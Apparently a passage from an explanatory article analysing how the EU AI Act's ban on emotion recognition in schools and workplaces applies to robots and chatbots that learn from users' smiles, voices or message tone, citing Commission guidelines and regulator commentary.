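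The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban as allowing a language-learning app to infer emotions if people use it on their own, but not if a school requires its students to use it. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a system that monitors students' attention as an example of a banned practice. A European preschool therefore probably could not use the 2016 version of Tega, which scored children's faces for positive emotion and engagement.

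A robot that only counts smiles is a harder case, because the guidelines treat concluding that someone is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that they are smiling. A company might argue that its tutor only counts smiles, although designers usually reward smiles as a sign of pleasure, and the guidelines cover expressions used to infer an emotion. The guidelines don't discuss smiles used as a training reward. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also finds it unclear whether the ban covers moods, or systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

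Companies can still use emotion recognition systems outside work and education. A call centre, for example, may track its customers' emotions but not its employees', so a voice assistant could learn from how callers sound. The EU AI Act classes such systems as high-risk, but the rules for that category don't apply until 2 December 2027. A separate ban on manipulation applies only when a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and a friendly voice would rarely do that.

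Since August 2026, chatbots must also tell users they are talking to an AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). This may do little to weaken the expression route, since the students who copied the Einstein android's smile already knew it was a robot.

The ban on inferring emotions covers faces, voices and typing patterns, but not the content of text. A school's chatbot could still learn from how cheerful pupils' messages are, which is how the 2019 chatbots learned.
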